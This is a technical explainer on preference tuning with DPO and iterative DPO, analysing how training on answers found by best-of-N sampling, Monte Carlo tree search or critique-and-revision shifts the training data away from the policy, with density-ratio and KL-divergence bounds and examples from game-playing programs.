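# Distribution mismatch when preference tuning trains on answers found by search

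## Preference tuning and where its training pairs come from

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that can already answer questions, collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better answer in each pair, and train the model to favour it. They use it to make models more helpful, less harmful, or more accurate at tasks such as mathematics. Originally, people compared two ordinary answers from the model. Many recent pipelines get the answers from a search instead. A program generates dozens of answers and keeps the best, builds a solution step by step while trying alternatives, or criticises a draft and rewrites it. The resulting answers are usually better than what the model writes unaided, but the model would seldom have written them without the search, which may change what it learns from them.

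### From a preference to a training signal

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token, conditional on the prompt $x$ and on the prefix, the part of the answer written so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out:

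$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The policy, $\pi$, is the model in training, seen as this distribution over answers. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

Learning from such pairs requires an assumption about how the judgements arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the gap between two scores:

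$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

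The model is a simplification, and real preferences can violate it. Zeng and colleagues imagine three people who each rank three answers consistently, but differently. Two of them prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce these combined preferences, because they form a cycle.

Before 2023 the standard method had two parts. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high reward while penalising drift from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage:

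$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and is zero when the two are the same. If a policy always gives one answer, and the reference model gives that answer with probability 1 in 100, the policy is $\log 100\approx 4.6$ nats from the reference model. The penalty subtracts $\beta$ from the reward for each nat. This keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is still accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

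Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from the known solution of the penalised objective,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

in which $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

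$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, but it is the same for both answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

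The quantity $\hat r$ acts as an implicit reward: it is positive for answers that training has made likelier and negative for those it has made less likely. The loss falls as the chosen answer's implicit reward pulls ahead of the rejected one's. Its gradient shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

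The last bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front of it weights each pair. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair gets a weight of one half. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight drops to 0.27 when the chosen answer's log-ratio is 10 nats above the rejected answer's, and to 0.05 when it is 30 nats above. If it is 10 nats below, the weight rises to 0.73. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model's text could degenerate. The outer $\beta$ scales the whole step.

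The remaining symbol, $\mathcal{D}$, is the dataset. The reinforcement learning objective averages over answers that the policy itself writes, whereas DPO averages over the pairs in the dataset and does not directly constrain the probability of any other answer. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which a reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and gives none to a third. The dataset holds one pair, in which the first answer beats the second, and no information about the third. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second answer has probability zero, however the policy divides its probability between the first and third. The reinforcement learning objective has no such solution, because any probability on the third answer would make the KL penalty infinite.

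### One round of iterative DPO

In the original DPO procedure, described by Rafailov and colleagues, both answers in a pair come from the reference model and people choose between them. Rafailov and colleagues also expected developers to reuse public datasets, whose answers often come from another model. For that case, they advised first training the reference model to imitate the chosen answers, to reduce the mismatch between its answers and those in the dataset.

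Iterative DPO deals with the gap by repeatedly making new pairs from the current model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) describes a typical recipe and gives the settings in its appendix. One round goes as follows.

1. Sample. For each prompt, the current policy writes 8 answers.
2. Judge. A reward model scores all 8.
3. Pair. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The other six drop out.
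4. Train. The policy takes up to 1,200 steps on the DPO loss with these pairs.
5. Reset. The trained policy becomes the reference model for the next round.

The judge is normally a separate model that developers train beforehand on an existing set of preferences. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that such a judge was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on newly generated answers.

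Resetting the reference model each round lets the policy drift further from the initial model over several rounds than it could in one. Suppose every round reached its exact optimum under one unchanging reward. Each round would multiply the policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalise, so after $T$ rounds the result would be the initial policy times $\exp(Tr/\beta)$, renormalised. A single round with the penalty cut to $\beta/T$ would give the same policy. Five rounds at $\beta=0.1$ would therefore allow as much drift as one round at 0.02. Errors accumulate in the same way. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that a policy biased by noisy preferences becomes the next round's reference model and carries the bias into the next objective.

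Some pipelines therefore skip the reset. *SVSR* (2026), which trains image-reading models to check and correct their own reasoning, keeps the reference model fixed at its starting point. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests both continuing from the previous round's model and restarting from the initial model each round. In both cases, the reference model is the one that the round starts from.

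Even in the standard loop, the pairs match the policy only at the first training step, because the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. SVSR increases this mismatch by storing pairs in a buffer and drawing training pairs from it over several rounds.

### Why developers search for answers

Plain sampling often yields pairs that provide little training signal. On hard problems the samples may all be wrong. If a policy solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 8 samples contain no correct answer 92% of the time, and the "chosen" answer is then just the wrong answer that the judge scores highest. On easier prompts the samples can be too alike. *AIPO* (2024) notes that answers from the same recent model are so similar in quality and format that the reward model has trouble ranking them. The labels on such pairs may be little better than random.

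The simplest response is best-of-N, which samples $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For the problem above, 256 samples contain at least one correct answer 92% of the time. The five-step loop already includes a small search of this kind, with $N=8$, and also takes the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one.

Tree search spends the same effort more selectively, by deciding part of the way through an answer where to continue. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, joined it to iterative DPO. Their program divides a solution into steps and lets the policy propose several candidates for each next step. It then walks down the resulting tree many times, at each point taking the step $a$ with the largest value of

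$$Q(s,a)+c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}$$

where $s$ is the prefix so far and $s'$ is the prefix with the new step added. $Q$ is the current estimate of how good the step is, $p$ is the policy's probability for it (adjusted for length), $N$ counts earlier visits, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term favours steps that the policy finds likely and the search has seldom tried. A finished solution earns 1 if its result is correct and −1 if not. The program adds the model's own estimate that the reasoning so far is right, and passes the outcome back up the tree to update each $Q$. At every depth, the candidate with the highest $Q$ and the one with the lowest form a preference pair, so the two sides share a prefix and differ in a single step.

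Refinement starts from a finished draft. A critic, which may be the same model under a different prompt, identifies the draft's flaws, and a reviser uses the critique to write a new version. Sometimes the reviser also receives a hint or the correct result. Refinement can produce a good answer to a prompt on which thousands of independent samples would fail. The training pair usually has the revision as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one.

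None of these fully removes the need for outside help. Xie and colleagues' initial policy did so poorly on MATH, a set of competition math problems, that they added correct reasoning steps from the dataset to the training data.

### The precedent in game-playing programs

Researchers trained neural networks on the output of search well before they did so with language models. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues used a slow planner to produce training examples for a fast network. For most games, the planner simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, which took seconds. The network learned to pick the planner's move from the last four screen images and could choose each move in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

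In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a network to play the board game Hex by repeating a cycle. The network learned from the search, then guided the next search, which became stronger and supplied better examples. They valued search because it finds sequences of moves "potentially far away from the apprentice policy", where the apprentice is the network. AlphaGo Zero applied the same cycle to Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that it started from random play and, after three days, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

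Xie and colleagues cite AlphaZero as their model, but their method differs from it in two ways. AlphaZero's network learns to match the whole distribution of moves that the search recommends in a position (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). DPO has no such target and only widens the gap between two answers. AlphaZero also searches during real matches, so it meets the kind of positions it trained on. A language model usually has to answer without search after preference tuning, so it is closer to the Atari network of Guo and colleagues.

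Even in games, search also needs sufficiently accurate value estimates to improve on the network, according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023). The rules of chess determine who won, but the judge of an essay or a half-finished proof is often another model.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Answers are on-policy if they are sampled from the current policy given only the prompt, and off-policy otherwise. Many writers use "on-policy" more loosely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classes iterative DPO as on-policy because the current policy generates the candidates. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the data for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, as on-policy in the sense that some of the answers came from the model being trained. Under the strict definition, the 8 samples in the loop above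 are on-policy, but the best and worst of them are not, because selection changes how often each kind of answer appears.

The word "off-policy" covers several differences, which a small example can separate. The prompt is, "Pens come in packs of 6, and a pack costs 4 euros. How much do 30 pens cost?" The policy usually writes, "Each pen costs 4 euros, so 30 pens cost 120 euros." A critic with the answer key points out that the price is per pack. The reviser then writes, "The price is not per pen but per pack. 30 pens are 5 packs, so they cost 20 euros." The revision becomes the chosen answer and the draft the rejected one. Suppose the policy on its own would write something like the revision once in 200 attempts.

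Answer mismatch means that the search distribution $q(y\mid x)$ differs from the policy's distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$. For example, an answer that the policy produces once in 200 attempts is the chosen answer every time its pair comes up in training.

The prefixes in the training data also differ from those the policy writes in use, which is called prefix mismatch. Because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, training adjusts the probability of each token given the words before it in the data. The policy learns to write "5 packs" after a sentence about the price per pack. In use, it will usually have written "Each pen costs 4 euros, so" instead, and the chosen answer contains no example of how to recover from there. The rejected answer contains that prefix, but training on it only lowers the probability of "120" without showing what should replace it.

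Finally, there is an information mismatch, because the reviser had information that the deployed model will lack. The revised answer opens by denying a claim that isn't in the prompt, because the reviser was replying to a draft and a critique. If $c$ is that extra material, the reviser wrote from $\pi(y\mid x,c)$, but the policy is trained to produce the same words from $\pi(y\mid x)$. The policy may learn to read prices more carefully, but it may also learn to open its answers by correcting mistakes nobody made or, where the hint contained the result, to state a number without working it out.

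The three mismatches often occur together, but not always. In best-of-N, the writer had only the prompt, so there is no information mismatch in the writing, even if the judge has an answer key. In the tree search of Xie and colleagues, the policy similarly proposes each step from the prompt and the prefix alone, although the known result helps decide which prefixes are kept. Anthony and colleagues took board positions from the network's own games and used search only to choose the move, which largely removes prefix mismatch but leaves answer mismatch.

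The Atari work had all three mismatches. The planner chose moves that the network would not have chosen, its games led to screens that the network would not have reached, and it read the console's memory while the network received only pixels. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of the difference in screens by letting the partly trained network play most of the games while the planner supplied the moves to learn from. With the same total of 800 games, average scores rose in five of seven games, from 175 to 215 in Breakout but hardly at all in Beam Rider. Prefix mismatch had therefore hurt performance, though the effect varied a good deal from game to game.

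Data closer to the policy may not always be better. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models for one round either on their own answers or on answers from a public dataset, with the same judge labelling both. They then measured how often a grader preferred the trained model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers, correcting for length. Llama-3's rate rose from 24.6% to 34.0% after training on its own answers, but only to 27.7% after training on the public ones. Zephyr, which started out weaker, gained more from the public answers, rising from 8.1% to 20.8%, compared with 13.7% after training on its own. The public answers did not come from search, so these results are only indirect evidence about training on answers that did.

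Search helps because its answers differ from the policy's. That difference is also the suspected source of trouble, since the policy trains on answers it rarely gives, after prefixes it rarely reaches, and these answers sometimes depend on information it will not have. The questions are how much of the improvement from search survives when the policy answers without it, and which of the three mismatches accounts for the loss.

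## How far best-of-N, tree search and refinement move from the policy

The density ratio and the KL divergence both measure how far a search distribution $q$ is from the policy $\pi$ on a given prompt. The density ratio $q(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$ is how many times as likely the search is to return an answer as the policy is to generate it. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ is the average logarithm of that ratio over the answers the search returns. The policy $\pi$ is the one used at the time of the search, which in the usual iterative loop is also the reference model. For best-of-N, both measures have an upper bound that depends only on $N$. For tree search, the bound grows with the number of steps, and refinement has no upper bound.

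### Best-of-N

An answer can win only if it is among the $N$ samples. The chance of that is at most $N$ times the answer's probability under the policy, so the density ratio is at most $N$. This bound holds however the judge chooses, even if the judge has an answer key.

The exact distribution takes one more step. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. All $N$ samples score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$. If no two answers tie, then, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show,

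$$q(y\mid x)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$$

Since $F(y)-F^-(y)$ is just $\pi(y\mid x)$, dividing by it gives the ratio in the form used by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*:

$$\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=F(y)^{N-1}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\left(\frac{F^-(y)}{F(y)}\right)^{i}$$

The sum lies between 1 and $N$, and is close to $N$ for a good answer whose exact wording is rare, which is the case for any long answer. The ratio is then about $N F^{N-1}$. With $N=16$, it is 16 for the best answers, 3.3 for an answer at the 90th percentile and 0.0005 for a median one. Only the top 17% of answers become more common.

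The KL divergence follows from the same expression. When every answer is rare, the percentile $u=F(y)$ of an ordinary sample is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the percentile of the winner has density $Nu^{N-1}$. So

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\le\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This comes to 1.20 nats for $N=8$, 1.84 for $N=16$ and 4.55 for $N=256$. For large $N$, each doubling adds about 0.7.

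Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had used as the exact value, is only an upper bound and can be far too high. If a policy has two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. They found the same kind of gap in a real model, Gemma 2 9B, where the formula was already loose at around 20 samples when the prompt asked for the capital of France.

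A judge that only marks answers right or wrong has a similar effect, because all the right answers tie. Suppose the policy is right with probability $p$ and best-of-N picks at random among the correct samples. Best-of-N then multiplies the policy's probability of giving each correct answer by $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$, which is never more than $1/p$. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, best-of-1,000 at most doubles the probability of any correct answer.

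The ceiling of $N$ applies to the average over all runs of the search, including those that find no correct answer. A pipeline that needs one correct and one incorrect answer must discard prompts where every sample fails. Suppose the policy solves a problem once in 200 tries. Best-of-16 returns a correct answer 7.7% of the time, about 15 times the policy's own rate. But if the prompt stays in the dataset only when a correct answer turns up, the chosen answer is always correct, which is 200 times the policy's rate. Beirami and colleagues analyse a related procedure, sampling until an answer passes a threshold, and find that its divergence from the policy is exactly $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a single sample passes. Here that is 5.3 nats. Filtering makes such prompts rarer in the dataset, but the chosen answers to those that remain lie further from the policy than $N$ suggests.

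Preference tuning also uses the worst of the $N$ samples. By the same counting argument, a given pair of best and worst answers is at most $N(N-1)$ times as likely as it would be in two independent draws, or 56 times for $N=8$.

The divergence is much larger in the other direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a bound of $N-1-\log N$ on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$, which is 12.2 nats for $N=16$. The policy could plausibly write any of the chosen answers, but they include hardly any of the middling answers it usually writes.

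Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N also solves the penalised objective of preference tuning when the reward is essentially $\log F(y)$, the logarithm of the answer's percentile, and the penalty strength is $\beta=1/(N-1)$. For $N=16$, $\beta$ is about 0.067. This reward mostly punishes bad answers. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile raises it by 2.2, while moving from the 99th to the 99.9th raises it by less than 0.01.

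### Choosing at every step

A simple form of tree search builds an answer in $T$ steps. At each step the policy writes $b$ candidates, the program keeps the best one, and the policy continues from there. Every choice raises the ratio by a factor of at most $b$, so the ratio for the whole answer is at most $b^T$. The KL divergences of successive steps add up, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\le T\left(\log b-\frac{b-1}{b}\right)$$

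Beirami and colleagues prove a version of this for answers of varying length, replacing $T$ with the expected number of steps. With 4 candidates at each of 8 steps, the ratio can reach 65,536 and the divergence can reach 5.1 nats.

The 32 candidate steps take about as much compute to generate as 4 complete answers. Best-of-4 on complete answers has a ratio of at most 4 and a divergence of at most 0.64 nats. Best-of-N would need about 440 complete answers to have a ceiling of 5.1 nats. This is why step-by-step search is efficient and why its output can be so far from the policy. The ceilings are worst cases, though. If only one of the eight choices affects whether the answer is right, and the program makes the others roughly at random, the real shift is close to that of a single choice.

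### Monte Carlo tree search

A program that chooses step by step can't go back. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the alternatives and returns to them as it gathers more information. In Xie and colleagues' implementation, each iteration consists of selection, expansion and backup.

In selection, the program starts at the prompt and at each prefix takes the step with the highest sum of estimated value $Q$ and a bonus for steps with high policy probability and few visits. Suppose a prefix has had 16 visits and the constant $c$ is 1. One step has a value of 0.6, a policy probability of 0.5 and 12 visits, so it scores $0.6+0.5\times4/13=0.75$. Another has a value of 0.3, a policy probability of 0.3 and 1 visit, so it scores $0.3+0.3\times4/2=0.90$, and the program takes it. If its value is still 0.3 after this visit, its score drops to 0.71 and the next iteration returns to the first step.

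Expansion begins when the walk reaches a prefix that has no continuations yet. The policy samples several candidate next steps, and the program keeps selecting and expanding until it has a finished answer. The reward $r$ for a step is the change in score from the old prefix to the new one.

Backup then works from the end of the answer to the start, updating the estimates at each prefix $s$. With $s'$ as the prefix after step $a$, and $\gamma$ as a discount on later rewards, the updates are

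$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma V(s'),\qquad V(s)\leftarrow\frac{\sum_a N(s')\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N(s')},\qquad N(s)\leftarrow N(s)+1$$

The value $V$ of a prefix is the average over its next steps, weighted by the number of visits to each. Since the search visits good steps more often, $Q$ measures how well the search does after a step, which may be much better than the policy would do alone. If the policy finishes correctly from a prefix 20% of the time, its average result is −0.6, counting 1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one. If the search finds the right continuation and sends 80% of its visits there, $V$ becomes 0.6. The step that led to this prefix can then become a chosen step, although the policy usually fails after taking it.

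Each preference pair consists of the best and worst next steps after one parent prefix. At each depth, the program multiplies each prefix's visit count by the range of its children's visit counts and picks the prefix with the largest product as the parent. A tree of depth $T$ yields $T$ pairs. The visit counts also soften the labels. If the chosen step had 9 visits and the rejected step had 1, the loss treats the label as having a 10% chance of being wrong.

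The policy samples both steps in a pair from the same prefix. Picking one of $b$ samples makes a step at most $b$ times as common as it is in the policy's own continuations of that prefix, so answer mismatch within each pair is small. Prefix mismatch can grow with depth, because each step in the prefix was also selected by the search. With 4 candidates per step, the pair at the eighth step follows a seven-step prefix that can be up to $4^7=16{,}384$ times as common in the data as in the policy's own output.

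The limit of $b^T$ on the ratio holds for the full search if every candidate is a plain sample from the policy. If the breadth narrows from $b_1$ at the first step to $b_2$ later, as in Xie and colleagues' search, the limit becomes $b_1b_2^{T-1}$. The tighter KL formula can fail because it assumes that the program settles each step before the policy writes the next. If a full tree has two steps and 4 candidates at each prefix, and only the second step affects the score, the program can choose the best of 16 second steps. This gives a KL of up to 1.84 nats, while the formula's limit is only 1.27. For a search that looks ahead and keeps what it finds, the safe limit on the KL is the logarithm of the limit on the ratio, $T\log b$, which is 11.1 nats for 4 candidates and 8 steps.

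Both ceilings disappear when some candidates don't come from the policy. For MATH, Xie and colleagues added steps from the dataset, which could have had any probability under the policy. They also put a correct example answer into the prompt with which the model evaluates its own reasoning, and on MATH this improved the evaluation from no better than chance to useful. But the example answer affects only the choice among candidates, so the ceiling on the ratio still holds.

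### Tree search as a penalised improvement of the policy

The selection rule looks like a rule of thumb, and its designers did arrive at it by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves an optimisation problem much like the one in preference tuning. Suppose the search has made $n$ visits in total to the $b$ steps after a prefix, $n_a$ of them to step $a$. Define the visit distribution as $\hat\pi(a)=(1+n_a)/(b+n)$. The score that decides the next visit is then

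$$Q(a)+\lambda\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat\pi(a)},\qquad \lambda=\frac{c\sqrt n}{b+n}$$

Each visit to a step raises its $\hat\pi$ and so lowers its bonus. Since the program always visits the step with the highest score, the scores tend to even out. The distribution that makes them all equal to some constant $\alpha$ is

$$\bar\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi(a)}{\alpha-Q(a)}$$

which is also the distribution $\mu$ that maximises

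$$\sum_a \mu(a)Q(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives the interpretation in terms of equal scores. The search therefore raises the expected value of the next step while incurring a penalty for moving away from the policy, and this penalty shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

For example, suppose the policy gives a poor step (value 0) a probability of 0.9 and a good step (value 1) a probability of 0.1, with $c=1$. The solution gives the good step a probability of 0.77 after 10 visits and 0.91 after 100. The KL penalty here runs in the opposite direction from the one in preference tuning, and would be infinite if the search gave zero probability to a step that the policy might take. After 100 visits, the poor step still has a probability of 0.09, whereas with the preference-tuning direction and the same $\lambda$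 it would have only 0.0003.

If the values stay fixed, the visit distribution for $b$ candidate steps after $n$ total visits differs from the exact solution by at most $(b-1)/(b+n)$ for any step. With 4 candidates, this limit is 33 percentage points after 5 visits and 6 after 50. Small searches are unreliable partly because a newly found good step needs many visits before the counts reflect it. Grill and colleagues compared the exact solution with visit counts in MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has up to 18 actions. Using the exact solution helped considerably at 5 simulations per move but made little difference from about 24 upwards.

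The result explains why Xie and colleagues can describe their search as an operator that improves the policy, but it guarantees less for language models than for board games. It applies only to the next step after one prefix and doesn't limit the shift over a whole answer. Search in chess can consider every legal move, but their search compares only the few steps the policy proposed. AlphaZero's network learns to match the visit distribution, while the DPO loss has no term that keeps a step's probability near $\bar\pi$.

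### Refinement

A revision $y$ depends on the draft $d$ and the critique $k$ that the reviser read. Someone who sees only the prompt and the final answer has to allow for every draft and critique that might have come in between:

$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_{d}\sum_{k}\pi(d\mid x)\,\kappa(k\mid x,d)\,\rho(y\mid x,d,k)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the critic's distribution and $\rho$ is the reviser's. The policy's probability for $y$ does not appear in the sum. In best-of-N, that probability limited the ratio because every candidate was drawn from $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$, but a revision is drawn from $\rho$, which can be large where $\pi$ is small. This is true even if all three roles use the same network, because the reviser works from a different prompt. Some pipelines also use a different network for the reviser, such as the separately trained refiner in *SPAR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

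Suppose the policy gives an answer with probability $10^{-6}$, and revision returns it one time in ten. The density ratio for that answer is 100,000, and best-of-N would need at least 100,000 samples per prompt to reach it.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the correct result in the reviser's prompt along with the failed draft. Including the result tends to widen the gap. An ideal reviser would use it only to pick out the policy's own correct answers, keeping their relative frequencies. If the policy is right with probability $p$, every answer from this reviser would have a ratio of $1/p$, as if the policy had sampled until it succeeded, so the ratio is larger for harder problems. A real reviser can move further still, because knowing the result can help it write arguments that the policy would not have found.

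A revision can also closely resemble its draft and still be very unlikely under the policy, so resemblance is weak evidence that the two are close. In the pens example, the draft read, "Each pen costs 4 euros, so 30 pens cost 120 euros." Changing only 120 to 20 makes the result correct, but a policy that has just written that each pen costs 4 euros will almost never continue with 20.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ drafts of 200 tokens, each with its own critiques. Developers could estimate it by averaging $\rho(y\mid x,d,k)$ over sampled drafts and critiques, but a modest sample will usually miss the few rare drafts that account for nearly all of the sum. These drafts are rare because a revision borrows much of its wording from one draft, and most other drafts make that wording extremely unlikely. Developers can easily compute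 $\rho$ for the draft and critique that occurred, but this is the probability of the revision given that draft and critique, which may be thousands of times larger than $q(y\mid x)$. Importance weights, which correct for a mismatch by multiplying each example by $\pi/q$, therefore lack a usable denominator for refined answers.

### Answers the policy could give but practically never does

Strictly speaking, no density ratio is infinite. A language model computes its next-token probabilities with a softmax, a function whose outputs are always positive. Every possible answer therefore has some probability, and formally lies in the policy's support. (Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens do set some probabilities to zero.)

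An answer with probability $p$ appears about once in every $1/p$ samples. If that probability is one in a million, 256 samples have a 0.03% chance of containing the answer, and a 95% chance takes about 3 million samples. An answer that is never sampled in training can't earn a reward, so it is effectively impossible for a method that learns only from the policy's own samples. Best-of-N stays within the policy's practical support, meaning the answers it can realistically sample, because it chooses among answers the policy has just written. Refinement is useful because it can return answers from outside that support, but this also makes it risky.

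These probabilities have to refer to kinds of answer, such as all correct solutions or all solutions that use a certain idea, because any exact text has a tiny probability even when it is ordinary. If a policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.8, that exact answer has a probability of about $10^{-19}$. The density ratio still makes sense for kinds of answer, because the ratio for a group is an average of the ratios of its members. If a search returns a kind of answer 100,000 times as often as the policy does, some wording of it has a ratio at least that large.

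### The cost of learning an unlikely answer

So far the distances are between the data and the policy. Training is supposed to move the policy towards the better answers, and that movement has a minimum size. Suppose a kind of answer has probability $p$ and training raises it to $\eta$. The cheapest way to do so is to multiply the probability of every answer of that kind by $\eta/p$ and of every other answer by $(1-\eta)/(1-p)$, because any further rearrangement only adds to the divergence. The new policy $\pi'$ therefore satisfies

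$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\ge\eta\log\frac{\eta}{p}+(1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-p}$$

The table gives this minimum in nats.

| Initial probability | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Raised to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.18 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.21 | 1.96 | 4.44 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 6.21 | 12.11 |

The penalty for making an answer reliable grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. An answer that is 5,000 times rarer incurs about three times the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, raising a one-in-a-million answer to 50% incurs a penalty of 0.62 units of reward, which a clear difference in quality could easily justify. An answer with a large density ratio can therefore still be worth learning, though the policy must change a lot on that prompt.

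Rao and colleagues use the same inequality to argue against large $N$. If a problem yields its first correct answer only at the $N$th sample, they estimate the success rate $p$ as $1/N$. The drift needed is then about $\eta\log N-H(\eta)$, where $H(\eta)=-\eta\log\eta-(1-\eta)\log(1-\eta)$ depends only on the target $\eta$. On this account, larger searches bring in problems that take more drift to learn. The estimate of $p$ is rough, since one success in 16 tries is compatible with a success rate between about 0.2% and 30%. When they average over this uncertainty, the drift needed still grows as $\eta\log N$.

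One proposal is to sample only two answers and revise one if both fail. The inequality doesn't support that step, because the minimum movement from the policy depends on $p$ and $\eta$, not on how the answer was found. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a revised solution requires at least as much movement as one that took 1,000 samples to find. Refinement does save computation, and training on its pairs may be more efficient for other reasons.

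### Several rounds

If training succeeded completely, the policy at the end of each round would match the search distribution, and the next search would start from that policy. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-$N$ to the output of best-of-$N$ is the same as applying best-of-$N^2$ to the original policy. After $M$ rounds of fully successful training, the result would be best-of-$N^M$. Five rounds with $N=8$ would amount to best-of-32,768, with a divergence of up to 9.4 nats from the initial policy.

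Repeated rounds of best-of-N move the policy much faster than repeated rounds with a fixed reward, where five rounds at one penalty strength have the same effect as one round at a fifth of that strength. If the reward were fixed at the $\log F$ that corresponds to best-of-8, five rounds would amount to only best-of-36. Best-of-N moves faster because it ranks answers against the current policy, so an answer at the 90th percentile in the first round may be below average in the second. Step-by-step search compounds even faster. With 4 candidates, 8 steps and 3 rounds, the probability ratio can reach $4^{24}$, or about $3\times10^{14}$, and the divergence can reach 25 nats.

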